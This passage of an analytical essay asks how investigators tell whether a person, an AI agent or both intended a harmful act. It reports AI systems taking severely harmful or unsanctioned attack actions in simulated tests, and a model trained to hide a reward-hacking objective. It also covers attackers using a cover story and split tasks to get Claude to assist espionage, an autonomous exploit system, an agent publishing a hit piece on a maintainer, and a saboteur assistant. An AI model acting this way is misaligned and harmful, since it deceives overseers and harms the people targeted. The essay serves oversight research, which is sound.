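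A model may also notice that its surroundings are fake without suspecting that anyone is testing its conduct. Aditya and Gerson call this simulation awareness, and it may make harmful behaviour more likely. In Anthropic's simulated challenge, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. The two newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Test results may therefore overstate how dangerous a model is if it only recognises a simulation, or understate the danger if it suspects a test of its conduct.

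The results for GPT-6 Astra make both explanations harder to generalise. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models. But the model also stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may not show what it would do on the real internet.

Anthropic's training evidence has the same weakness, because its tests were simulated too. Training that improves a model's conduct could also make the model better at recognising tests. The lower rates found so far could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both, so they are not enough to show that the newer models would behave as well outside a test.

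### Motives that researchers planted

Investigators cannot check their answer in any of these cases, because nobody has an independent record of the model's motive. Aditya and Gerson recommend combining methods that are likely to fail in different ways. The evidence against Mythos 5 is fairly strong by this standard, since fresh instances, changing answers and resampling all indicate that its stated belief did not follow from the evidence. But agreement between methods cannot show how often investigators using them would be wrong.

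One way to study this is to deliberately give a model a motive and see whether investigators can identify it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in the program that scores answers during training. The model learned, for example, that this program supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate even where it didn't belong. It also exploited supposed flaws that the researchers had told it about but not trained it to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits.

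Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. Four teams are too few to establish how often such audits succeed, but the result shows that investigators can sometimes recover a motive that a model has learned to hide.

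A planted motive may be easier to find than one that developed by accident. Researchers usually give the model a single clear objective and leave traces of it in the training data, whereas Kimi K2.5 seemed to have several motives that depended on one another. Investigators who know there is something to find may also search longer than they would after an ordinary incident. A fairer test would include some models with no planted motive, to measure how often investigators report one that isn't there.

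Researchers can also train a tendency into a model and observe how it then behaves. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat for rewards, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did. This shows that training a model to cheat can make it more willing to attack. The result doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did, since Mythos 5 was one of the eight ordinary models. Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning but found no definite cause.

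## How can an observer tell whether a person, a machine or both are acting?

The developers who investigated the 2026 incidents knew which model had acted and could run it again. The maintainer who receives the code change can't do that, and doesn't know whether a person, an AI agent or both produced it.

Early research on social media bots sorted accounts into people and programs. *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* (Chu et al., 2010) added a third group, cyborgs, for people who post with a program's help and programs that a person sometimes helps. Its classifier used the regularity of an account's timing, the text of its posts and other account details, and it made the most mistakes on cyborgs. Text has since become a weaker clue because language models can write much as people do, so observers have to rely more on timing.

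### Timing the posts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network that opened in January 2026 and, in principle, lets only AI agents post. Within days, accounts had claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. But the agents had human owners who could tell them what to post, and a security flaw let anyone post as any agent, so the posts weren't reliable evidence of what AI agents do when nobody directs them, though many people took them that way. Security researchers found that only about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

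Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes them on a regular schedule called a heartbeat. According to Li, an agent woke every four hours or more, looked at the site and decided whether to post. An owner who wants a post immediately doesn't wait for the heartbeat, so Li expected human involvement to make the timing uneven. Li measured this unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their mean.

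| Gaps between posts, in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | Score | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.18 | Autonomous |
| 0.1, 0.2, 9, 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.76 | 1.5 | Human-influenced |

Scores below 0.5 counted as autonomous, scores above 1 as human-influenced, and anything in between as unclear. Dividing by the mean makes an account that posts every hour comparable with one that posts every day.

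Over two weeks, 55,932 accounts published 226,938 posts, but only 9,838 of them posted at least five times, the minimum for a score. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear.

Li also looked for the first account to mention each of six topics that had attracted attention, including machine consciousness and Crustafarianism. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous, and Li concluded that people had probably staged most of the episodes through their agents. However, Li could score only four of the six accounts, and four scored accounts picked at random would have a 51% chance of including none that looked autonomous. The first account to use a word also may not have made the topic popular, especially since Li's search terms for consciousness included words as common as "existence".

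The topics also became rarer after a shutdown that disconnected every agent from the site. Anti-human posts, for example, fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%. Li inferred that people had been sustaining the topic. That may be right, but the topic could also have faded on its own, as jokes and fashions do, or declined because many of the early accounts never came back.

### Does uneven timing mean that a person is involved?

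Li compared the timing scores with two other possible signs of human involvement: content, such as advertising or phrases that suggest a completed errand, and the profile of the owner's X account. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Li suggests that each captures a different kind of human influence. But timing may instead reveal little about human influence, which would also explain the result, and Li had no accounts of known status to test which explanation is right.

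Some of the classifications look doubtful. One group of 118 posts repeated the slogan "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans", and the method classified all of them as human-influenced because their timing was very uneven. A person may well have been behind them, but a simple script is at least as likely to have posted them.

Li's main check used the shutdown of Moltbook, which went offline on 31 January and came back on 3 February, when owners had to log their agents in again. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had uneven timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li argues that this confirms the method, since accounts under closer human control should return first. But every agent needed a person to log it in, so the order of return may reflect only which owners were paying attention. Li also reports that the share of accounts that looked autonomous rose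 to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and attributes this to autonomous agents resuming before human operators. Li counts both results as support for the method, although the two explanations contradict each other.

The shutdown may also have distorted the scores. Li calls it a 44-hour outage, but the times in the paper show that it lasted about 68 hours. If an agent posted exactly every four hours for two weeks except during the outage, that single gap would raise its score from 0 to about 1.6, well into the human-influenced range. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing this one.

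An agent that makes its own decisions can look irregular even without an outage. If it wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of those occasions, its score will be about 0.71, which Li would count as unclear. In general, the score is

√(1 − q)

where q is the chance that the agent posts each time it wakes. To score below 0.5, it has to post more than three-quarters of the time. The method is therefore likely to recognise an agent that posts mechanically and miss one that is selective, although the selective one is arguably more autonomous.

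Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting after 40 days. The timing of 99 was uneven, but the typical gap between an account's actions was under four minutes, and often under one. The busiest account acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no human could do by hand. Zerhoudi and colleagues combined posts and comments, whereas Li used only posts, so the scores are not directly comparable. They still show that a program working in bursts will have uneven timing without any human help.

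The two studies also differ on the heartbeat interval, which Li gives as four hours and Zerhoudi and colleagues give as 30 minutes by default. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that Moltbook changed its instructions to agents six times in 40 days. If an agent was instructed to change its schedule and did so, its activity would look less regular as a result.

Regular timing is not proof of autonomy either. As Li acknowledges, an owner could send prompts on a schedule to imitate a heartbeat.

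Timing is better evidence that several accounts have the same operator. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the first part of Li's data, nearly all of them on one day. On the 877 posts where two or more of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent accounts would be very unlikely to comment so close together so often by chance. The four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so an observer looking for repeated text might not have connected them.

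Even a perfect timing test would show only what triggered a post. Suppose an owner writes a personality file that tells an agent to promote a cryptocurrency, then leaves the agent alone. Its scheduled posts look autonomous, but the advertising serves the owner. If another owner types "post something now", the resulting post looks human-influenced, even though the agent chose the topic. Li accepts that the method detects human influence and that intent "must be assessed through other means".

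An agent's description of itself is not much help. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared what Moltbook agents wrote with the interests in their profiles. It counted a match only if the two were more similar than 95% of randomly paired profiles and messages. 11.03% of comments and 5.83% of posts matched, compared with the 5% expected from random pairing, so the profiles revealed almost nothing about what the agents would write.

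### Finding the machine's moves in a chess game

Chess officials look for players who choose most of their own moves in a game but take some from an engine, a program that plays better than any human. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and strong chess player, developed the best-known statistical test for detecting this kind of help. It builds on a model that he and Guy Haworth described in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011).

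An engine first scores the possible moves in a position. The model then estimates how likely a player is to choose each one:

p_i = p_0^E, where E = exp((δ_i / s)^c)

Here p_0 is the probability that the player chooses the engine's top-rated move, and p_i is the probability that they choose another move, which the engine rates as worse by δ_i. A low s means that the player notices small differences between moves, and a high c means that they seldom make big mistakes. If there are only two sensible moves, the player chooses the better one 67% of the time when the other is worse by s, and 80% of the time when it is worse by 4s and c is 0.5.

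Like β in the noisy-choice model, s and c allow for mistakes. But Regan and Haworth didn't have to guess them, because they could estimate them from thousands of games by players with known ratings. Adding up p_0 over all the positions a suspect faced gives the number of times that an honest player with the same rating should agree with the engine. The test then calculates

z = (actual agreements − expected agreements) / standard deviation

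A related test checks whether the suspect played better overall than their rating predicts, which can help catch someone who sometimes plays the engine's second choice.

For example, suppose an honest player would agree with the engine on half of 270 moves, about as many as officials might analyse from a nine-game tournament. The expected number of agreements is 135, with a standard deviation of about 8. A cheater of the same strength who takes every fifth move from the engine should agree with it about 162 times, for a z-score of 3.3. Officials have to decide how high a score must be to count as suspicious.

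| Threshold for z | Honest players wrongly flagged | Cheats caught, if they take every fifth move from the engine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 63% |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 21% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 3% |

Someone who took every move from the engine would score about 16 and be flagged at any of these thresholds. Players who cheat only occasionally are much harder to catch. A threshold of 3 would flag most of them, but if officials tested 100,000 honest performances, it would also flag about 135 innocent players. A threshold of 5 would probably flag no innocent players, but it would miss nearly all the occasional cheats.

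Cheating is easier to detect over more games, because the expected score grows with the square root of the number of moves. To reach an expected score of 5, a player who cheats on every fifth move needs 625 moves, or about 21 games, while one who cheats on every twentieth move needs 10,000 moves, or more than 300 games. These calculations treat all positions as equally difficult and all moves as independent, so the real error rates will differ somewhat. A young player who has improved faster than their rating will also agree with the engine suspiciously often. A high score is therefore most useful alongside other evidence, such as a hidden phone.

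The maintainer can't easily copy this method. Chess officials can compare a player's moves with an engine's, and they have a huge record of games that people played without help. There is no single best way to write a code change, and many honest programmers now use AI, so code that resembles a model's is not suspicious in itself. Chess officials also have less need to infer a motive, because the rules forbid an engine's help whatever the player's reason for using it.

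### Judging autonomy in a cyberattack

Investigators of cyberattacks usually have to work from the traces attackers leave. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by the security research group Unit 42, describes a ransomware case in which an attacker used AI agents to break into a company's network. Unit 42 found that the attack took less than 10 hours and estimated that human teams would normally need about two weeks. The attacker queried several AI models in parallel and used structured text files to pass information between agents. The attacker's scripts also looked AI-generated, and in negotiations the attacker confirmed using AI.

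The speed and the files are good evidence that machines carried out most of the steps. The attacker's statement is weaker evidence, because a criminal who wants a ransom has a reason to sound formidable. None of this shows that the agents chose what to do. Unit 42 concluded that a person set the objectives and made the important decisions, while the agents carried them out and adapted to what they found. Over the ten hours, a person who checked in every ten minutes could have made 60 decisions.

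The mix of human and machine action can also change from one stage of an attack to the next. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports a case in which the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a set of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing technical problems and changing network addresses without an operator. There is no single answer to whether this attack was autonomous, but an investigator can ask whether a person, a machine or both chose the target, planned each stage and carried it out.

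An agent's instructions are the most direct evidence, and investigators sometimes get them by luck. In a case reported by IT Brew, an attacking agent accidentally started a file server in its own home directory, which let Unit 42 read its configuration files and the attackers' instructions to the models. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes more campaigns in which agents used standard hacking tools but left distinctive traces. Investigators can use such traces to identify an agent's work, but they need the instructions or something similar to learn what its operator asked for.

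On 16 November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the attackers used a system Google named exploit_agent. Whenever a software maker publishes a security fix, the system compares the code before and after the fix, identifies the flaw it fixed, writes an attack that uses the flaw and runs it. According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, the system was on an exposed server, along with data from victims. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

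The software and the stolen data are strong evidence that the attacks ran unattended, but they don't suggest that the system came up with the aim. Someone set it up and supplied the keys that gave it access to AI models. Many of the victims were French websites in media, entertainment and education. An operator may have chosen them, or they may have been hit because their software had flaws the system could exploit.

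A Russian comment in a settings file could point to a person, a machine or both. It was an instruction for the user to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". Google relied on Russian comments like this to identify the attackers as Russian speakers, and did not name a group or government. But the mention of a chat suggests that a chatbot may have written the comment for its user. If so, the comment is mainly evidence of the language the user used with the chatbot, and someone who wanted to look Russian could have asked for comments in Russian.

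Investigators sometimes express autonomy as a percentage. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cite a 2025 attack on about 30 organisations in which AI agents did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic believes a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The percentage measures how much of the work the agents did, which may be very different from how much control they had. If agents take 1,000 steps and a person makes five decisions, the attack is more than 99% automated, but the person may have chosen every target.

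An observer can no longer safely infer from the scale of an attack roughly how many people were behind it. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that a researcher watched a single hacker use AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also warn that attackers may spread their work over several AI models and companies, so that no single observer sees enough to recognise it. By contrast, OpenAI had records of what its agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

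Nobody knows how common fully autonomous attacks are. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or may have done so. It classifies the AI as autonomous in 25 attacks, semi-autonomous in 67 and assisting a human in 197. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) describes building the list in a few weeks and expects some entries to be wrong. The list has only one independent publisher for 201 of the attacks. Its evidence grades concern whether the attackers used AI, so even a "confirmed" case may have weak evidence about how much the AI did alone. The list is good evidence that most published reports describe people and AI working together, but it can't show how often each kind of attack happens.

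### What an identity check establishes

Another approach is to require participants to prove what they are before they act. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed in *Personhood Credentials* (2024) that a trusted body, such as a government, could check that someone is a real person and issue them at most one credential. The holder could prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing their name, and websites could not link the holder's accounts by comparing records.

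If such a scheme had allowed each owner one account on Moltbook, the site's 17,000 owners could have had at most 17,000 accounts instead of 1.5 million. But a credential shows only that a person obtained it and that someone with access to it is now using it. The holder can let an AI agent write every message, or sell the credential to someone else. The maintainer would learn that a real person obtained the credential used to submit the code change, but not who or what wrote the change.

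Agent IDs would label the machines instead. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend them for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Each agent would have a lasting credential that others can verify cryptographically, so an operator could record what each agent did and recognise it when it came back.

An attacker can leave the ID off, and a missing ID is weak evidence of hostility unless nearly all honest agents carry one. Suppose 1% of agents are hostile and none of those carry an ID. If half of the honest agents carry one, an agent without an ID has about a 2% chance of being hostile. If 99% of the honest agents do, the chance rises to about 50%.

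Attackers can also use a victim's AI systems, in which case a valid ID would identify the victim rather than the attacker. In the ransomware case, the attacker used stolen keys to run the victim's AI services, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention an attack in which hackers took control of their targets' AI agents to help steal data.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that identity mechanisms help to answer what an actor's "intentions are". They can help indirectly, because an ID connects an agent to its past conduct and perhaps to its operator, whom an investigator can then question. But an operator can give the same agent new instructions every day, so its past conduct may be a poor guide to what it is doing now. Even when the agent and its operator are both known, they may have different aims, and working out what each intended is a separate problem.

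People with verified identities can hide their motives too. The imaginary spies in the polygraph example were all employees whose names their agency knew. The hired auditor and the attacker who propose the same code change could both show valid passports.

Identity can still change how people behave. A contributor who can't return under a new name has more to lose by attacking, unless they are using somebody else's name.

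## Whose intention is it when a person and an AI act together?

Suppose the maintainer learns that a person and an AI agent produced the code change together. The maintainer would see the same deletion whether the person wanted access to users' machines and used the agent to get it, or the person asked only for a faster program and the agent decided to delete the verification step.

Philosophers have two main accounts of what it takes for several agents to intend something together. One explains the joint intention in terms of the members' own plans. The other treats some groups as agents with beliefs and goals of their own.

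### Plans that fit together

People on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to one another, but they aren't walking together. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman gives five conditions that he thinks are enough for people to be acting together. The table applies them to two friends travelling to Boston, and to a person who uses an AI agent for an attack without telling the agent that it's an attack.

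| Condition | Two friends | A person who hides an attack from an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends the joint activity | Both intend that they go to Boston | The person intends a break-in, and the agent works on a faster program |
| Each intends it to happen partly through the other's intention | Neither plans to get the other there by force | The person needs the agent not to know the plan |
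| Each intends their detailed plans to fit, and adjusts to the other | If one books a flight, the other doesn't book a train | Only the person knows what the plans have to fit |
| Each keeps the intention only while the other does | Neither would go alone | The person would switch to another tool |
| Each can find out that all this is so | They have talked about it | The person conceals it |

The friends can have different reasons for going. One may want to see a sister and the other a baseball game. Evidence that two agents planned an act together is therefore not evidence that they had the same motive. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* suggests that an activity may stop being shared if one participant's motive is too manipulative, such as gaining control over the other.

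Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so a team that fails one of them might still share an intention. It is also unclear whether an AI agent can meet them, since researchers dispute whether language models have goals. A coding agent does write plans and revise them when its partner objects, which is much of what Bratman asks for. It is more doubtful that an agent meets the fourth condition, because it may keep working after the person has lost interest, or drop the project when the session ends although the person still cares.

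### A team with a view of its own

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, counts something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. He argues that some firms, courts and governments qualify, because social scientists can't explain what they do without treating them as agents. People can also act together without forming a group agent, as when workers on strike have a joint aim but the agents are still the individual workers.

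The best argument that a group can have a mind of its own comes from a problem with voting that Pettit (2003) calls the discursive dilemma in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. Suppose one person and two AI systems prepared the code change. They agreed to delete the verification step only if it noticeably slows the program and other code repeats the check.

| | Does it slow the program? | Does another part repeat it? | Should we delete it? |
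|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Yes | No | No |
| AI system A | No | Yes | No |
| AI system B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the team votes on the deletion itself, it keeps the step. If it votes on the two questions and follows the answers, it deletes the step, although two of its three members think that is wrong. A team that follows its members on every question may contradict itself, but staying consistent can mean adopting a conclusion that most of them reject. If there were three questions and a different member answered "no" to each, all three members would oppose the deletion, but a team that voted on the questions would still delete the step.

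Nobody overruled the two members who had opposed the deletion, but an investigator who interviewed the members one at a time would learn of their opposition and might conclude that AI system B had overruled them. To explain the deletion, the investigator would need to know how the team makes decisions as well as what its members believe.

Pettit points out that the votes can also be months apart. A group settles one question in March and another in April, and in May finds that the two answers commit it to an answer on a third. If AI agents with no memory of earlier tasks cast some of those votes, the team may have no current member who knows why it holds that view.

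The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that if each member intends the group to be consistent, those intentions explain the result without a group mind. This seems right for a team of three, because the members' beliefs and the voting rule explain the deletion completely, and the person may have written the rule. The votes may also be insincere. If the person had cared most about keeping the step, they could have answered "no" to the question about speed, and the team would have kept it.

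The idea of a group agent is more useful when an aim persists as members change, as it does in a company or an intelligence agency. Even then, a member need not share the group's aim. In the encyclopedia's example, a student's physics research exists because the United States wants to win the space race, but the student only wants a career. An AI system could likewise contribute to a group's goal without ever representing it.

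### Five ways to divide an aim

In most teams of people and AI systems, one side gives instructions and the other carries them out, rather than both voting on what to do. Investigators want to know which side wanted the harm. At least five arrangements could explain the deleted step.

| Arrangement | Who wanted what | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| A shared aim | The person and the agent both work towards access to users' machines | Instructions that state the aim, and an agent that protects it when an obstacle comes up |
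| A hidden aim | The person wants access, and the agent works towards a faster program | A cover story, tasks split so that none gives the aim away, and an agent that stops when told the truth |
| Exceeded instructions | The person wants a faster program with its safeguards intact, and the agent removes one anyway | A limit in the instructions, and a person who reverses the change on finding out |
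| A result without means | The person wants a faster program by Friday and would rather not know how | A target with no limits, and a person who avoids asking questions |
| A shaped wish | The person wants the step gone because the agent steered them towards it | A person whose wishes changed during the conversation, and other users whom the same model steers the same way |

Nearly all of this evidence is in the instructions and conversation logs, which the maintainer doesn't have. But the maintainer could offer a different change that makes the program just as fast but keeps the verification step. Someone who wanted only speed should accept. If whoever replies argues for deleting the step anyway, the person, the AI or both probably want something else, although the maintainer still won't know which of them wrote the reply.

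Logs can leave the question open too. The request "make start-up faster" might come from an attacker with a hidden aim, a manager who doesn't care about the means, or an honest programmer. They differ in what they knew, and an attacker who expects an investigation will keep anything incriminating out of the log.

It can be equally hard to say whether an agent exceeded its instructions. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that people usually describe the result they want much more clearly than the authority they are giving. Someone who asks an assistant to organise a busy week may be happy for it to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. If they never said so, an assistant that cancels the meeting goes against their wishes without breaking any instruction.

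An AI's influence may be hardest to detect when it has shaped what the person wants, because the person is sincere. Mirsky and colleagues note that an assistant can change someone's decision by choosing which facts to mention, even if all of them are true. Suppose the agent tells the contributor that the verification step accounts for half the start-up time and that users have complained, but not what the step is for. The contributor will honestly tell the maintainer that they only wanted a faster program. One omission could be an oversight, but it would be evidence of steering if the agent repeatedly left out facts only when they counted against the option it recommended.

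### A cover story for Claude

The 2025 espionage campaign, in which AI agents did 80–90% of the work, is the best-documented example of people hiding their aim from an AI. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was doing defensive testing. Their software also split the attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and each task looked legitimate by itself.

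The people's aim is fairly clear from the decisions they kept for themselves. They chose the targets and approved the move from scanning a system to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the selection of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

What Claude believed is less clear. Anthropic writes that the attackers "convinced" it, but Claude could have been told the cover story without believing it, and in 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw a similar claim about Claude's beliefs. Some of the tasks also fit the cover story badly. A security tester might copy passwords to show a client what an attacker could do, but has little reason to sort the client's data by its value as intelligence. Anthropic says both that Claude lacked the wider context and that it kept track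 of its work over several days. How suspicious Claude should have been depends on how much of the operation each copy of it saw.

Anthropic could test this by replaying the early conversations without the cover story. If Claude then refused, the cover story would be an important part of the explanation. If it carried on, the attackers may not have needed to deceive it.

Claude also told the attackers that it had obtained credentials that turned out not to work, and sometimes made up data. These errors hampered the operation. Anthropic attributes them to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things confidently. This is a more likely explanation than deliberate resistance, because models make such mistakes in legitimate work too. A higher rate of false reports in this campaign than in legitimate security tests would be evidence of resistance.

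The attackers look like a group agent. Claude's notes let one operator take over from another, and the attackers seem to have passed their access to other teams, so their aim persisted when the people working on it changed. Claude was hardly a member of this group. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) requires members to go along intentionally with the group's guidance. If Claude believed the cover story, it meant to follow the guidance of a fictitious security firm rather than that of the attackers.

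### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. As Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, called the project a social experiment, and denied ordering the post or reading it before it went up.

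Shambaugh weighed three explanations in a post that the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instruction or approval | 75% | The posts appeared too quickly for a person to have written them, and the agent later apologised and attacked nobody else |
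| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could message the agent throughout, stayed anonymous and waited six days to come forward |
| A person pretended to be an AI agent | 5% | No AI agent was known to have done this before |

The speed and style of the writing are good evidence against a human author. But they do little to distinguish between the other two explanations, because an agent told to attack Shambaugh would have written just as fast. Choosing between those two depends heavily on the account of an operator who had good reason to play down their part. Shambaugh's odds are a reasonable judgement, but outsiders can't check them because the only activity logs available are from GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

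The operator's account doesn't clearly describe an agent that exceeded its instructions, either. The operator had told the agent to blog often about its work, and answered its questions about other people's comments with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". These instructions are closer to specifying a result without saying how to achieve it. When the agent reported that people were angry about the post, the operator told it to "act more professional" and kept it running. This suggests that the operator didn't much mind an attack, though it doesn't show that they had wanted one.

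The agent's combative manner may have come from a file that described its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", along with an instruction not to be an asshole. It also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file, and the operator said they did not know when some of the lines had appeared. Spelling mistakes suggest that a person wrote parts of the file, while other parts read like AI text. If the operator wrote "Don't stand down", the agent was playing a character the operator had chosen. If the agent added the line itself after weeks of reading and posting online, its behaviour may have had a cause nobody intended.

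### Asking for a result and not the means

A person who leaves the means unsaid can get something without having to ask for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in experiments reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants privately rolled a die ten times and received as many cents as the number they reported for each roll, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers randomly assigned them a way of instructing it.

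| How the participant handled the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. The second let its 801 participants choose whether to delegate, and the half who delegated behaved in much the same way.

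The number of options might explain part of the pattern, but random choice can't explain all of it. The dial had seven settings, so someone who turned it at random would choose full accuracy only 14% of the time. People who wrote the six rules at random would hardly ever produce an honest set, yet three-quarters of participants produced one. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

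Because people were assigned to groups at random, the gap between 95% and 15% means that at least 80 people in 100 would report honestly themselves but not set the dial to full accuracy. It would be misleading to say that all of them wanted to cheat, or that none of them did, because what they asked for depended on whether they had to state it explicitly. They also seemed to understand the machine, at least in the training condition, where a separate group mostly predicted correctly what each set of examples would make it do. A vague instruction is therefore weak evidence that the person had no dishonest aim.

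In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI assistants. They did not ask the AI to cheat significantly more often than they asked the humans. In this experiment and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human assistants followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models followed about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

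When a human assistant carries out a dishonest request, an observer learns something about the assistant, because many people would have refused. The observer learns much less when one of these models complies, because the models followed nearly every request in the die game, honest or not. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Of the warnings tested, the one that reduced cheating most was a sentence forbidding false reports, added to the end of the user's instructions.

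Someone who sets the dial to profit might later say that the machine decided to lie. Current law leaves little room for this defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares, and ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Criminal prosecutors still have to prove the person's own state of mind. The defence therefore helps an operator who didn't foresee the harm more than one who hid an aim from the AI. List proposes going further by allowing autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can act as moral agents or somebody has accepted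 liability for them in advance.

### Spotting a saboteur on the team

An AI system may also work against the people it is supposed to help. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) tested whether language models could notice this. The study used records of 25 teams, each with three people and an AI assistant that suggested answers to trivia questions. Every team played 25 rounds. The assistant was helpful for the first ten, then followed a strategy designed to exploit the trust it had earned. Across all the teams, it attacked in 260 of the remaining 375 rounds and behaved well in the others to keep that trust.

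The judges were language models that read the players' chat, everyone's answers and how much the players trusted one another. They then classified the assistant as helpful or malicious. The assistant was malicious in half of the ten-round records, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

| What the judge saw | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds | OpenAI's o3 | 82% correct |
| Ten rounds | GPT-4.1 | 81% correct |
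| Ten rounds | GPT-4o | 51% correct |
| One round | Any model without extra training | Never called the assistant malicious |

After training on 50 examples, a small model using single rounds caught every attack but raised some false alarms. Waiting for several suspicious rounds before accusing the assistant gave about 78% accuracy.

The judges may have had an easier task than this suggests. Musaffar and colleagues write that they withheld the questions and the correct answers, but the prompt they print lists the correct option in each round's data and describes the malicious assistant as one that deliberately gives wrong answers to sabotage the team. A judge with that information could do well by counting the assistant's mistakes, although the researchers say simple rules did not easily detect the sabotage. A maintainer seldom has an answer key and doesn't know in advance what kind of sabotage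 to look for.

As with the polygraph, most accusations would be false if saboteurs were rare. If 1% of AI assistants were saboteurs, and a judge correctly classified 82% of saboteurs and 82% of other assistants, only about 4% of its accusations would be correct.

People can correctly accuse an AI assistant of sabotage and still not know whose aim the sabotage served. The assistant in these games worked against its team because researchers had designed it to. An employee's AI assistant that gives bad advice might be following a rival company's instructions or pursuing a goal it picked up in training, and the advice could look the same either way.

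### Swapping the person or the model

Investigators can run a counterfactual test on a team by replacing the person or the model, keeping the task the same, and seeing whether the harmful behaviour persists. The invented numbers below show four possible results of this swap test.

| Original pair | New person, same model | Same person, new model | Most likely source of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
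| 60% | 5% | 58% | The person's instructions |
| 60% | 57% | 4% | The model |
| 60% | 5% | 4% | The combination |
| 60% | 58% | 59% | The task, or something both models share |

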